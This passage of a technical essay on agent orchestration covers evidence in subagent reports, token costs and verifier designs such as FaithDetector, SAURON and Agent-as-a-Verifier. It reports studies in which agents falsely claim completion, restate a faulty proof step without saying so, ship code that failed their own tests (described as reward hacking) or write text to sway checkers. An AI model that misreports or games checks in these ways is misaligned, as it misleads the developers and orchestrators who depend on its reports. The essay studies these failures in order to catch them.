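- **Premature exit:** the agent stops without addressing one of the conditions.

They then gave agents LiveLedger, a running list of the conditions that the evidence had and had not confirmed for each candidate answer. A model updated the list after every search. For an agent based on the open model gpt-oss-120b, accuracy rose from 39.1% to 50.7%, and the share of underverified answers fell from 76.3% to 49.8%. Telling the agent to recheck the conditions before answering reduced underverified answers almost as much, to 52.9%, but raised accuracy to only 41.3% and took about 27 more turns.

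The gain in accuracy is stronger evidence for LiveLedger than the change in the underverified share, because gpt-oss-120b both wrote the lists and judged which answers were underverified. For Tongyi DeepResearch, accuracy rose by only 2.2 percentage points and the underverified share hardly changed.

An orchestrator can use the same idea in its brief by listing the conditions and requiring a source or "not verified" for each. This doesn't work as well for questions that ask for every example, such as all the clinical trials of mRNA vaccines that began in 2024. *DeepSearchQA* (2026), a benchmark of such questions, says deciding when to stop searching is perhaps the most critical difficulty. It also found that agents often list the same item more than once, so a long list is poor evidence of a thorough search.

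Agents are bad judges of when to stop searching. In *CAVEAT* (2026), a test of shopping agents, the agents often said they had searched enough, in both successful and failed runs. On one hard set of tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 50 times, each time stopping at the first of 88 pages of results and buying an acceptable product instead of the best one. Reporting that it had looked at page 1 of 88 would have given the orchestrator much more information than reporting that it had searched enough.

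Allowing a subagent more actions won't necessarily make its work complete. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), where agents handle cases on behalf of patients, 71% of the incomplete runs ended because the agent declared itself finished, and only 21% because it reached the limit on actions. Of the 717 final summaries in which the agent clearly claimed completion, 32% came from incomplete runs. The orchestrator should therefore ask each subagent to report where it stopped and why, along with its results.

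### Planted items, and files that agents read without understanding

A coverage record shows that a line entered the agent's context, but not that the agent understood it. A file also counts as touched even if the agent read very little of it. In 17.8% of the OverclaimBench runs that touched every file, the agent read less than half of the lines. Even when agents had read every line needed to identify a defect, they failed to report it about one time in six.

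The orchestrator can test for omissions by planting a few known defects in a copy of the files and checking whether the worker reports them. For the search in the second repository, it could plant one call in `scripts/`, one in a settings file and one under a second name. A worker that used the narrow command would miss all three.

The planted items need checking too, because a worker shouldn't be penalized for missing a defect that isn't really there. Smyth and colleagues checked that a model reported each defect when shown only the relevant files, and that it stopped reporting the defect once they repaired it. For defects spread over several files, they also checked that no smaller set of those files was enough to reveal the defect.

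Finding a few planted items doesn't show that a worker is thorough. If a worker misses one item in five at random, it will still find all five planted items 33% of the time. The orchestrator would need to plant 14 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss. Real defects may also be harder to find than planted ones. A missed item is more informative because it proves that the worker overlooked something. The coverage record can then show whether the worker opened the file containing that item.

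A subagent that opened the file may still have recognized the material instead of checking it. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single file with a faulty proof and asked for the usual sign-off. In the runs where the model approved the proof, it restated the faulty step in its correct form without mentioning the change. It also reported that every step had a justification, when the faulty step was the only one without any. A coverage record would have shown only that the model had read the whole file. If the brief had required an exact quotation of each step, a simple text match would have failed on the step the model corrected.

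## What does evidence cost in tokens and context?

Quotations, test logs and coverage records give the orchestrator more to read, while delegation is meant to give it less. The added cost is small. Suppose ten workers each return eight claims, with a paragraph-long quotation for every claim. If the orchestrator runs on Claude Fable 5.2 and takes another hundred turns, the quotations add about 48 cents to the job. Using pointers to stored quotations reduces this to about 14 cents. The effect of the extra text on the orchestrator's judgment is much harder to determine, and developers disagree about how much of a worker's record an orchestrator should see.

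### Four costs

A quotation in a report costs something in four ways:

1. The worker writes it. Output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens on the models in the table below.
2. The orchestrator reads it for the first time.
3. The orchestrator's model processes it again on every later turn, because each request includes the whole conversation so far.
4. It competes with everything else in the context for the model's attention.

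Garg describes tokens as a cost you pay once, whereas context affects every later decision. But tokens carried from turn to turn are billed again each turn. Prompt caching makes this cheap. The developer stores the processed form of a conversation and charges less for it if the next request begins with the same text.

Anthropic's *Prompt caching* and OpenAI's *Flagship models* listed these prices in late November 2026, in dollars per million tokens:

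| Model | New text, stored in the cache | Cached text, each later turn | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.00 | 0.20 | 40.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.50 | 0.10 | 10.00 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, prompts up to 100,000 tokens | 0.125 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 12.50 | 1.00 | 50.00 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.50 | 0.10 | 10.00 |

At these prices, Anthropic's cache lasts five minutes and OpenAI's lasts 30.

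### Quotations or pointers?

The ten workers return 80 claims in all. Including a 150-token quotation with each claim adds 12,000 tokens to the orchestrator's context, while a 20-token pointer for each adds 1,600. If the orchestrator opens one pointer in ten, it loads eight quotations, which add 1,200 tokens for a total of 2,800.

The saving depends on how many pointers the orchestrator opens. Let *q* be the length of a quotation, *r* the length of a pointer, *e* the number of tokens that opening a pointer adds, and *p* the share of pointers opened. The two methods cost the same when

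*q* = *r* + *pe*, or *p* = (*q* − *r*) / *e*.

With the numbers above, *p* is 130/150, or 87%. The orchestrator could open 69 of the 80 pointers and still use slightly fewer tokens than if the workers had sent every quotation.

That calculation assumes that opening a pointer returns exactly the quotation and that asking for it costs nothing. The answer changes a lot without these assumptions:

| What opening one pointer adds | Share at which the costs are equal |
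|---|---|
| The 150-token quotation | 87% |
| The quotation and a 50-token tool call | 65% |
| A whole web page of 2,500 tokens | 5% |

If the worker's pointers are only web addresses and the orchestrator opens eight pages, it will read 20,000 tokens on top of the pointers, based on the average page length in Anthropic's *Pricing*. The total will be almost twice as many tokens as the quotations would have used. A single research paper as a PDF can take 125,000 tokens. A pointer therefore needs a line number or a position in the text, and the tool that opens it should return only that part.

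The worker should include short quotations along with the path to their source, because leaving them out would save almost nothing. In claim 5, it included both the path to the saved page and the vendor's sentence about removing `send_batch()`. By Anthropic's rule of thumb, 150 tokens is about 110 words, but that sentence has only eight words and takes roughly as many tokens as the path.

### What happens over many turns

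Suppose the workers run on Sonnet 5.5 and the orchestrator on Fable 5.2. The orchestrator already has 100,000 tokens in its context when the reports arrive, and it takes 100 more turns.

| Cost | Quotations in the reports | Pointers, one in ten opened |
|---|---|---|
| Workers write the evidence | 12.0¢ | 1.6¢ |
| Orchestrator reads it for the first time | 12.0¢ | 2.8¢ |
| Orchestrator carries it for 100 turns | 24.0¢ | 5.6¢ |
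| Orchestrator opens eight pointers at once | – | 3.6¢ |
| **Total** | **48.0¢** | **13.6¢** |

The last cost includes an extra request, which processes the existing 100,000 tokens again. If the orchestrator opens the eight pointers one at a time, it makes eight such requests and the total doubles to 27.6 cents.

If the orchestrator opens the pointers at the start, the break-even share in tokens stays the same regardless of the job's length. But the gap between quotations and pointers grows by 9,200 tokens every turn. After 100 turns, the model has reprocessed 1.2 million tokens of quotations, compared with 280,000 tokens for the pointers and the opened evidence. On GPT-6 Astra, which has a higher price for cached text, the quotations cost $1.20 and the pointers and opened evidence cost 28 cents.

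Delegation can also cause the cache to expire. Anthropic counts the cache's five-minute lifetime from the start of a request, so it includes the time the model spends writing its response. The three subagents in Garg's session with known running times took about five and a half, seven and twelve minutes, so an orchestrator that simply waited for them would have lost its cache before the first one finished. On Fable 5.2, storing 100,000 tokens again costs a dollar, 50 times as much as reading them from the cache. A one-hour cache avoids this but costs $16 per million tokens to fill instead of $10.

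A few thousand tokens can also push a conversation into a higher price band. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, prompts of more than 272,000 tokens cost twice as much. If an orchestrator's context is at 265,000 tokens, adding the 12,000 tokens of quotations raises the price of each cached turn from about 27 to 55 cents. Adding the 2,800 tokens of pointers and opened evidence would keep it under the limit. Anthropic charges the same price per token across the million-token window of most recent Claude models, but Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much beyond 100,000 tokens.

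Deleting the quotations once the orchestrator has checked them can cost more than it saves. The cache works only up to the point where the new request differs from the old one, so the service has to process everything after the deleted text again. If 60,000 tokens have arrived since, the deletion costs about 60 cents and saves a quarter of a cent per turn, so it takes about 250 turns to recover the cost. Deletion may still make the model's context less distracting, but it is cheaper to keep the quotations out in the first place.

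### What the extra text does to attention

Quotations from ten workers take up just over 1% of a million-token window, which leaves plenty of space. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* states that the model can coordinate more than a thousand workers. At the same rate, quotations from a thousand workers would take 1.2 million tokens and wouldn't fit. The pointers alone would take 160,000, so the orchestrator would need intermediate agents or a database it could query.

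Garg worries that extra text distracts the model long before the context window is full, and that a larger window gives irrelevant text more room to build up. Anthropic recommends isolating a subtask if it produces more than 1,000 tokens and most of them are irrelevant to the main task.

Neither gives a figure for the effect, so a developer can't use them to judge whether 12,000 tokens of quotations would do noticeable harm. Onweller and colleagues found a drop in supported claims after longer searches, but this is only a rough indication, because those agents probably took in far more text than 80 quotations. To find out, a developer would have to run the same jobs with and without the quotations and compare the results.

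A first step is to count the tokens that evidence uses. AAIF, an industry foundation for agent software, describes an agent at Port of Context that kept failing partway through its runs. It pulled so much raw text into its context that it used most of its budget and then reached a usage limit. The failures looked like the result of a faulty tool or the model performing poorly, and nobody found the cause until someone counted the tokens.

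### Should the orchestrator see the whole trace?

Garg believes subagents are useful mainly because they keep material out of the orchestrator's context. Running four agents at once also saved time in his session, but he considers that benefit ordinary. He wants failed attempts, repeated file reads and intermediate reasoning to stay in the subagent's context, while the orchestrator's context holds the design decisions and constraints that matter for the whole job. His standing instructions therefore prohibit the orchestrator from fetching a full transcript to answer a simple question. He calls this a working belief and didn't measure how much better the orchestrator works without the transcripts.

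Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, took nearly the opposite position in June 2025. *Context Engineering* (2025) quotes its first principle: "Share context, and share full agent traces, not just individual messages." Full traces matter because an agent makes many small decisions that it never reports. In Cognition's example, two subagents build parts of a copy of the game Flappy Bird. One makes a background that looks like Super Mario, and the other makes a bird that belongs in a different game. Each might honestly report that its part is finished, even though the two parts don't match.

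Evidence wouldn't prevent workers from making inconsistent choices. Suppose two workers replace `send_batch()` in different folders. One calls `submit_batch()` directly, and the other puts it inside a helper function that retries failed batches. Their diffs and test logs could all be correct, and the company would still end up with two ways of sending a batch. The orchestrator can catch this from the reports only if the workers list such choices as claims. A worker can report "I added a retry helper" in a few tokens, but it has to recognize that it made a choice.

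Full traces also cause problems, as Cognition's cofounder Walden Yan acknowledged in *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025). Subagents that start with the full history but work in parallel can still make conflicting decisions, because they can't see one another's new work. If they work one after another, the history eventually outgrows the context window. Cognition trained a separate model to compress the history, which again risks losing an important detail.

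Chase (2025), in *How and when to build multi-agent systems*, argued that the posts by Cognition and Anthropic had a lot in common despite their opposite titles. Both treated context as crucial, and in his view agents that mainly read are easier to combine than agents that write.

Cognition moved closer to this view in April 2026. It now says that a narrower class of multi-agent systems works, "where agents contribute intelligence while writes stay single-threaded". In these systems, several agents can investigate or advise, but only one at a time makes changes.

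ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026) reports that Cognition's general rule for these systems is still to share as much context as possible. For instance, when a small model queries a stronger one for advice, Cognition found it worked fairly well to send a copy of the small model's full context with a broad question such as "what should I do?"

But Cognition's code reviewer starts with only the diff, without the coding agent's history, and reads whatever code it needs. It finds an average of two bugs in each pull request that Devin writes, and about 58% of them are severe. Cognition credits the clean context, partly because a shorter context makes the model more perceptive and partly because the reviewer can question instructions that the coding agent accepted. The figures don't include a reviewer that saw the history, so we can't tell from them how much the clean context contributes.

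This division makes sense for orchestrators too. An agent that continues someone's work needs to know the decisions behind it, while an agent that checks the work can use just the result and the requirements. A stored trace with pointers into it serves both, because the orchestrator can load the part it needs. Cognition still considers it an open problem to pass on context without giving the receiving agent too much.

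### Ways to cut the cost

The amount of text in the orchestrator's context depends mostly on who reads the evidence, as this comparison for the same 80 claims shows:

| What enters the orchestrator's context | Tokens |
|---|---|
| A 150-token quotation for every claim | 12,000 |
| Quotations for two claims in eight, pointers for the rest | 4,200 |
| A 40-token excerpt for every claim | 3,200 |
| Pointers, with one in ten opened | 2,800 |
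| A 20-token verdict on every claim from an agent that reads the evidence | 1,600 |
| A 5-token verdict on every claim from code, and four failed quotations in full | 1,000 |

Pointers must lead to the right text to save tokens, and someone has to open them to catch an error. If one of the 80 claims is false and the orchestrator opens the pointers for eight at random, it has a 10% chance of checking the false one. It may also treat a claim as supported just because it has a pointer. If the report includes the quotation itself, the orchestrator may notice a mismatch without looking for one.

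The stored text can also change after the report. In Garg's session, while other agents were writing in the same folder, one agent ran `git stash`, which temporarily removes uncommitted changes, and then `git stash pop`, which restores them. Nothing broke, but an orchestrator that opened a pointer between the two commands could have found an older version of the file. A pointer to a commit, or to a copy stored by the harness, avoids this.

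Short excerpts use only slightly more tokens than pointers when the orchestrator opens one pointer in ten, and they show it some evidence for every claim. For code and logs, a few lines around the relevant one are often enough. An excerpt can leave out an exception or a heading, such as the heading that names the edition in the vendor's notice, so it should come with a pointer to the rest of the source.

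The orchestrator could also ask for full evidence only on claims that affect a decision. If the company will schedule its upgrade around the removal date, that claim needs a quotation, while a passing remark about the library's history may not. But the worker often doesn't know what the orchestrator will decide next, and a minor claim can become important later. Keeping a pointer for each of the other claims takes 1,200 tokens in this example and lets the orchestrator check them if needed.

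Code can do many checks before the orchestrator reads anything. Matching a quotation or verifying a signed message takes milliseconds and no tokens. In a sketch from UT Austin's *Parallel subagents*, ordinary code collects the workers' receipts, stops unless every receipt records that the tests passed, merges the branches and then reruns the tests on the combined result. The rerun is essential because a receipt alone doesn't show that the tests ran. A pass/fail result also leaves out the reasons, so the code should return the full evidence when a check fails. Code can check only what someone has written as a rule, and such rules usually don't cover whether a passage supports a claim.

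A separate agent can make that judgment cheaply at current prices. Reading a whole web page for each of the 80 claims would take 200,000 tokens, which Haiku 5.5 can process for about two cents if each request stays below 100,000 tokens. Using Fable 5.2 instead would cost $1.60 and leave all those pages in its context.

The drawback is that the orchestrator now depends on the reading agent's verdict. Anthropic says the most significant failure of verification agents is declaring success after one or two passing tests, and recommends telling them to run the complete test suite and try inputs that should fail. Cognition's reviewer doesn't have the user's request, so the coding agent has to filter the reviewer's findings to avoid out-of-scope work and endless loops. A reading agent should return the passage it relied on whenever it rejects a claim, and the orchestrator can test the agent by opening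 the evidence for a few of the claims it accepted.

### How much does delegation itself cost?

Evidence adds little to the tokens and context that delegation already uses. In Anthropic's tests, multi-agent systems typically used 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks, because each agent needs its own context, the agents have to coordinate, and results have to be summarized at each handoff. In one experiment, agents in the roles of planner, implementer, tester and reviewer spent more tokens on coordination than on the work. UT Austin repeats older figures from Anthropic that a single agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many.

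Most of these tokens are input. UT Austin's slides describe an Anthropic project in which 16 agents spent two weeks writing a C compiler. They read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, a ratio of 14 to 1, for just under $20,000. If each of the ten workers in the earlier example reads ten average web pages just once, they read 250,000 tokens in total. Writing out 12,000 tokens of quotations adds about 5% to that.

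However, the multiple varies a great deal with the design, and extra tokens don't reliably improve the answers. In *Do More Agents Help?*, Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared six multi-agent designs with a single agent, giving all of them GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, and the same tools. They tested each design on 3,302 tasks in mathematics, reasoning, reading, coding, following instructions and looking up facts, and repeated the test three times.

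| Design | Correct | Tokens compared with the single agent |
|---|---|---|
| EvoAgent | 79.7% | 1.27× |
| Single agent | 76.7% | 1× |
| ChatEval | 74.9% | 4.34× |
| LLM-Debate | 74.7% | 1.39× |
| Jarvis | 69.3% | 0.36× |
| CAMEL | 68.6% | 0.33× |
| AutoGen | 67.9% | 0.49× |

Only EvoAgent, which adapts its agents' instructions, beat the single agent overall. ChatEval used by far the most tokens and did slightly worse, though it was much better at following detailed instructions.

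ChatEval also lost correct answers. Fu and colleagues compared its first answer with its final one on 371 school mathematics problems. The agents' discussion turned 36 correct answers into wrong ones and corrected only 6. In at least one case, the correct answer was still in the agents' messages but didn't reach the final output. An orchestrator can guard against this by keeping the original answer and its working, and asking for a reason whenever a later agent changes it.

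Most of these tasks are short problems that nobody would normally delegate. The results were quite different on GAIA, a test that requires several steps of searching and reading files. Jarvis, in which a controller plans the task and assigns parts to other agents, answered 46.7% correctly, compared with 37.6% for the single agent, and used 28% fewer tokens. EvoAgent lost its advantage. These results come from one run. When Fu and colleagues switched to the model Qwen3-32B, the single agent beat all six designs. Fortune (2025) reports another case that favors multiple agents. Google researchers found that a coordinator with subagents did 80% better than a single agent on financial analysis, while agents working in parallel without a coordinator did 57% better.

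These comparisons didn't test whether the agents' reports included evidence, but they suggest that a developer should first ask whether a job needs ten workers. Two of Garg's four subagents worked on the same part of the code, and each had to learn its structure and conventions separately. He now prefers to keep tasks together if they require the same understanding, and limits himself to two to four agents at a time. Fewer workers would also produce fewer reports to check.

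### Is evidence cheaper than a repair?

In the cases that Yang and colleagues followed, clearing up a false report that had reached a developer took an average of 35 tool calls and 4.3 further messages. If each call makes Fable 5.2 reprocess 100,000 cached tokens, the calls cost 70 cents. If each message takes the developer a minute and the developer's time costs $60 an hour, the messages add $4.30, for a total of $5.

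Evidence pays for itself if

(reduction in the chance of a repair) × (cost of the repair) > (cost of the evidence).

To break even at 48 cents, quotations for all 80 claims would have to prevent one such repair in about every ten jobs of this size. Pointers, at 13.6 cents, would have to prevent one in every 37 jobs. In the sample of real coding sessions, more than a third of reports had an unfaithful claim, so a job with ten reports offers many opportunities to prevent a repair. But many false claims never lead to a repair, and attaching evidence helps only if something checks it.

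Most of the cost of a repair is the developer's time. Without it, a repair costs only 70 cents, and to break even the quotations would have to prevent a repair in about two jobs out of three, and the pointers in one out of five. The repair estimate is too high where the tool calls finished work that was needed anyway. It is too low where nobody notices a mistake in time, for example if the company believes that `send_batch()` will last until 2029 and its program stops working in 2027. The quotation that could have prevented that failure would cost very little by comparison.

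## How much should the orchestrator check, and does checking improve results?

Every check takes time or money, so an orchestrator should run quick, inexpensive mechanical checks on every claim and save slower or more expensive ones for the claims its next decision depends on. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent solved more tasks when a verifier checked its claims as it worked, though each run took about ten times as long. But researchers have hardly tested whether an orchestrator makes better decisions when subagents' reports include evidence.

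### When is a check worth its cost?

Let *p* be the chance that a claim is false, *d* the chance that a check would catch it if it is, *L* the loss from accepting it, and *c* the cost of the check. The check is worth running if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Here is the rule applied to the `send_batch()` job, with invented numbers:

| Check | *p* | *d* | *L* | *p* × *d* × *L* | *c* | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
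| Compare the commit in the test log with the delivered one | 2% | 100% | $50 | $1.00 | Under 1¢ | Yes |
| Rerun all the tests in a clean environment | 5% | 80% | $50 | $2.00 | 50¢ | Yes |
| Ask someone with access to read the live settings | 20% | 95% | $500 | $95.00 | $10 | Yes |
| Have a developer reread the 14 replaced calls | 1% | 90% | $50 | 45¢ | $5 | No |

An orchestrator can only guess these values, but the answer often stays the same even if the guesses are far off. For example, asking about the live settings would still be worthwhile if the chance of a problem were 3% instead of 20%.

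The rule ignores false alarms. If a check rejects a true claim, the orchestrator may send a worker to redo finished work. Let *f* be the chance of a false alarm on a true claim and *R* the cost of acting on it. The right-hand side then becomes

*c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *R*.

The extra term is close to zero for a comparison of two commits, but it can be large when a model judges whether a passage supports a claim, because models reject many sound claims.

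The orchestrator should first run the checks that need few resources, because a claim that passes one is less likely to be false. Yang and colleagues tested an automatic detector on a set of claims, about a fifth of which were unfaithful. Only 3.3% of the claims it didn't flag were unfaithful. Checking one of those claims again is therefore about a sixth as valuable as checking a claim that hasn't been screened, and even less valuable if the second check tends to miss the same errors.

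The loss from a false claim depends on what the orchestrator will do with it. In one report that Yang and colleagues examined, a wrong count left the rest of a comparison between two directories usable. But a developer who trusted the false report about the merged pull request could have released software without the fix. They recommend concentrating checks on claims that determine what someone merges, deploys or builds on. They also want checking to be routine, not prompted only by suspicion.

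### What random checks achieve

Suppose a report has 40 claims, of which four are false, and the orchestrator checks eight at random. The chance that all eight are true is

36/40 × 35/39 × … × 29/33 ≈ 39%,

so it finds at least one false claim about 61% of the time, assuming that the check never misses. Finding all four is much harder:

| Claims checked, out of 40 | Chance of finding at least one false claim | Chance of finding all four |
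|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36% | 0.001% |
| 8 | 61% | 0.08% |
| 16 | 88% | 2% |
| 21 | 96% | 7% |
| 32 | 99.9% | 39% |

Random checks are therefore a reasonable way to judge a worker, but a poor way to remove false claims from a report. If one of the eight checked claims is false, the orchestrator should check the remaining claims or send the report back. If all eight are true, the orchestrator has learned fairly little, because a report with four false claims would still pass this check 39% of the time.

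The orchestrator should choose the sample after the report arrives, so the worker can't take more care over the claims it expects someone to check. It should also check the important claims whether or not they are in the sample, because a random sample of eight claims from 40 would miss the removal date four times out of five.

### Who should do the checking?

| Checker | Best suited to | Main weakness |
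|---|---|---|
| Code | Quotations, commits, test counts, lists of files | Covers only what someone has written as a rule |
| The orchestrator | Whether a claim matters to the plan and agrees with other reports | The evidence fills its context |
| A separate verifier agent | Whether evidence supports a claim, and whether the work meets the requirements | May stop too early |
| A person | Unclear requirements and decisions with serious consequences | Slow and expensive |

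A verifier agent is useful partly because it starts with fresh context, as Cognition's code reviewer does. Anthropic's *Give Claude a feedback loop* distinguishes the verifier's final check from the tests and builds that an agent runs repeatedly during its work so it can fix its own mistakes.

Verifiers can also check too little, declaring success after a test or two. Anthropic calls this the "early victory problem" and recommends replacing "make sure it works" with specific instructions.

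Anthropic also provides sample code for a coding agent with a verifier. If the verifier finds problems, the code adds them to the requirements and the coding agent tries again, for up to three attempts in total. But the code takes the list of changed files from the coding agent's response. If the agent leaves out a file, the verifier starts with an incomplete list. It would be safer for the harness to generate the list from a diff.

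The verifier's "PASSED" is also a claim, and the harness can check it against the verifier's log. In the `send_batch()` job, the log should show 421 tests, including the skipped ones. If it shows two, the harness can reject the verdict without calling another model.

### FaithDetector: comparing a report with the transcript

Yang and colleagues' FaithDetector shows how much a verifier's instructions matter. Given a complete report and the transcript of the work that preceded it, the detector picks out the checkable claims and compares them with the transcript. It labels each claim faithful or unfaithful and gives the evidence and a reason. Its instructions are to look for the kinds of error that were common in the disputed reports, such as a real result from the wrong version.

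For the baseline, the same model, GPT-6 Astra, had access to the same material and was asked, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" The test covered 2,356 claims from 409 reports.

| Measure | FaithDetector | Plain request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Alarms that were correct | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

F1 combines the first two measures into one score, and macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for unfaithful and faithful claims.

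In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user moves down the page. The code had a "Load more" button instead. FaithDetector detected the mismatch, while the baseline found nothing clearly wrong with the report.

The comparison doesn't show which part of FaithDetector produced the improvement, because the baseline also had no fixed format for its answers. Yang and colleagues warn that their labels may share errors with the detector, which would inflate its scores. Even if those scores are accurate, the detector misses about one unfaithful claim in eight. They recommend using it to assist reviewers, not replace them.

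### SAURON: checking the checker's own findings

A verifier can misread a file or claim to have seen something it didn't. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with SAURON, a verifier that grades an agent's work against a list of criteria and must prove its own findings before using them.

In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to track February's spending and update a report on saving for a house. The agent replies "Done—report updated." One criterion is that the Amazon total in the saved report matches the account data. SAURON checks it as follows:

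1. A small model groups criteria that probably need the same evidence, and writes a short guide to the run.
2. An investigator searches the transcript and the final files with queries that return only small pieces. It finds a total of $1,147 in the report and $1,832.48 in the account data.
3. The investigator submits each finding with its exact location. A separate evidence verifier opens that location. Code compares exact values, and a model that sees only the claim and the cited passage judges anything that needs interpretation.
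4. The investigator proposes the verdict "unmet". A finalizer accepts this only if the verified findings support it, and saves them as a receipt.

Sanayei and colleagues tested SAURON on 100 jobs done by a personal-assistant agent, which people had already judged against a total of 2,586 criteria. SAURON, using GPT-5.6 Sol, had an F1 score of 0.96 for finding unmet criteria, compared with 0.92 for Gandalf, the strongest existing verifier. Checking the whole set with SAURON cost $298, or about 12 cents per criterion, 23% less than with Gandalf.

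They then removed parts of SAURON to see what each contributed:

| Change | Effect on F1 | Cost compared with full SAURON |
|---|---|---|
| No access to the transcript | −0.15 | 1.00× |
| Whole transcript loaded into context | +0.01 | 3.03× |
| No verification of the investigator's findings | −0.03 | 0.60× |
| Separate investigation for every criterion | −0.01 | 1.63× |

Access to the transcript mattered far more than verifying each finding. Verification costs roughly five cents per criterion, which by the rule above is worth paying for a payment or a release but may not be for a routine summary. An orchestrator loses very little by opening only the relevant parts of a transcript.

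SAURON's judgments differed from the human judgments on 65 criteria. In 48 of these cases, SAURON's interpretation of the criterion was stricter, and only three differences were about what the evidence showed. For an orchestrator that uses such a verifier, precise requirements will probably help more than another round of checking.

All 100 jobs came from one agent, Claude Opus 4.8. An agent can also mislead the model-based checks by writing text intended to influence them.

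### Agent-as-a-Verifier: does checking raise success?

FaithDetector and SAURON evaluate finished work. Sun and colleagues also sent their verifier's findings back to an agent during the job, so their experiment tests whether checking improves the work.

Their verifier has six roles, each a separate call to a language model:

- The extractor lists the claims in the agent's work.
- The compiler turns each claim into required checks. For the final result, it sees only the task and basic information about the starting files, so the agent can't make its own goal easier.
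- The critic looks for missing checks and for checks that would reject correct work.
- The oracle proposes a way to run each check.
- The executor runs it.
- The judger reviews the result and can order another run.

Ordinary software combines the results into a certificate, and no role can award a pass by itself. A check that crashes never counts as a success. The agent's record isn't enough to verify the final result, so at least one check has to examine what the agent delivered.

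Sun and colleagues gave the same agent, running GPT-5.6 Luna, three sets of tasks with and without the verifier:

| Tasks | Total | Solved alone | Solved with verifier | Solved only with verifier | Solved only alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 8 | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 87 | 63 | 73 | 16 | 6 |
| CyberGym (triggering known software flaws) | 50 | 37 | 45 | 11 | 3 |

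On one FrontierMath problem, the agent first gave the same wrong answer with and without the verifier. That answer differed from the correct one by about 10<sup>−15</sup>, too little for a numerical comparison to detect. The verifier disproved it with algebra, and the agent then found the right answer.

Each version attempted each task only once, so the individual results are uncertain. But across the three sets, the agent solved 30 tasks only with the verifier and 9 only without it. If the verifier made no difference, a split that uneven would occur about one time in a thousand.

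It is less clear that the evidence caused the improvement. The version with the verifier used much more computation, and Sun and colleagues didn't test an agent that used the same amount on extra attempts. On FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, the software also sent the agent back to work up to three times if it tried to stop without a certificate. On CyberGym, the software never sent the agent back and both versions had the same two-hour limit, but the agent still improved, so more working time is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

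The verifier also helped choose among finished attempts. For each of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, it ranked five attempts by their certificates. A successful attempt ranked first, or tied for first, on 80 tasks, compared with 74 when a verifier using the same model scored the transcripts. On 53 tasks the choice made no difference, because the attempts had all passed or all failed. On the other 36, the counts were 30 for certificates and 24 for transcript scores.

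In one attempt, an agent wrote a fast matrix program that received full marks from the benchmark. The verifier tried 4,083 inputs and found a valid one for which the program gave a wrong answer. The program had failed the agent's own stress test in a similar way, but the agent delivered it anyway. Sun and colleagues call this reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how work is graded), though it could also have been carelessness.

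The verifier failed when it relied on evidence the agent had produced. In one task, the agent had to find the document ranked fifth in similarity to a query, and it got the ranking wrong. The verifier accepted the agent's ranking and approved the answer. With a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, the verifier declined to give a full pass. But with either model, it approved a repaired database after checking the contents against the agent's own repair.

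A typical attempt at a Terminal-Bench task cost two cents and took three minutes, while certifying it took tens of minutes. Such thorough checking makes sense only if a wrong result would cost far more than the work did.

### Do orchestrators use the evidence they receive?

An ordinary orchestrator might receive excellent evidence and never open it. Yang and colleagues did not test how evidence affects recipients' decisions. To test this, researchers could write two reports on the same finished work, one with evidence and one without, and include the same false claims in both. They would then count how many false claims the orchestrator accepted, how many true ones it rejected, and how often the whole job succeeded.

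The closest substitute is a test by Sanayei and colleagues, who gave two existing verifiers the same work with and without its transcript. They inserted faults, such as invented claims and files that an agent reported saving but never saved, and compared each faulty run with a clean one. One verifier, Autorubric, normally reads only the agent's final response, much like an orchestrator with a bare report. The other, Gandalf, can also inspect the final files.

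| Verifier | Faults caught | Clean runs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Autorubric, response only | 51% | 68% |
| Autorubric with transcript | 84% | 13% |
| Gandalf, files only | 52% | 43% |
| Gandalf with transcript | 74% | 7% |
| SAURON | 97% | 2% |

Given only the response, Autorubric flagged clean runs more often than faulty ones. Both verifiers did much better with the transcript, but the test was bound to favor access to it because many of the faults were visible only there. SAURON's lead suggests that how a verifier searches the evidence also matters.

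These programs only had to find faults, whereas an orchestrator has to finish a task. When Hirsch and colleagues gave an orchestrator source snippets instead of its research agents' notes, its citations became more accurate but the quality score for its reports didn't improve. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) found in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* that orchestrators had a safer response available in 84% of tasks, but that it decided the outcome in only 25%. They also found that the labels on subagents affected which ones the orchestrators trusted.

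Orchestrators may overlook evidence, so the harness shouldn't leave every check to them. It can put the result of each mechanical check next to the relevant claim, and block code merges and payments until the required checks pass.

### The case for less checking

Better models make fewer mistakes, which lowers *p* and makes each check less valuable. Anthropic says that more capable orchestrators, such as Claude Opus 4.5, can increasingly evaluate subagents' work without a separate verifier. It still recommends one for weaker orchestrators, for checks that need special tools, and for workflows that require a formal checkpoint.

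Anthropic's guide for a later model, *Prompting Claude Opus 5*, goes further and tells developers to remove instructions such as "use a subagent to verify". Opus 5 already checks its own work, so these instructions make it check too much, and removing them saves tokens "with no loss in quality". The guide gives the same advice about software that adds separate verification steps, and its sample prompt forbids the model to use subagents to double-check its own work.

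More generally, instructions written for older models can become unnecessary. Anthropic reports in *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* that it removed more than 80% of Claude Code's standing instructions for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding tests.

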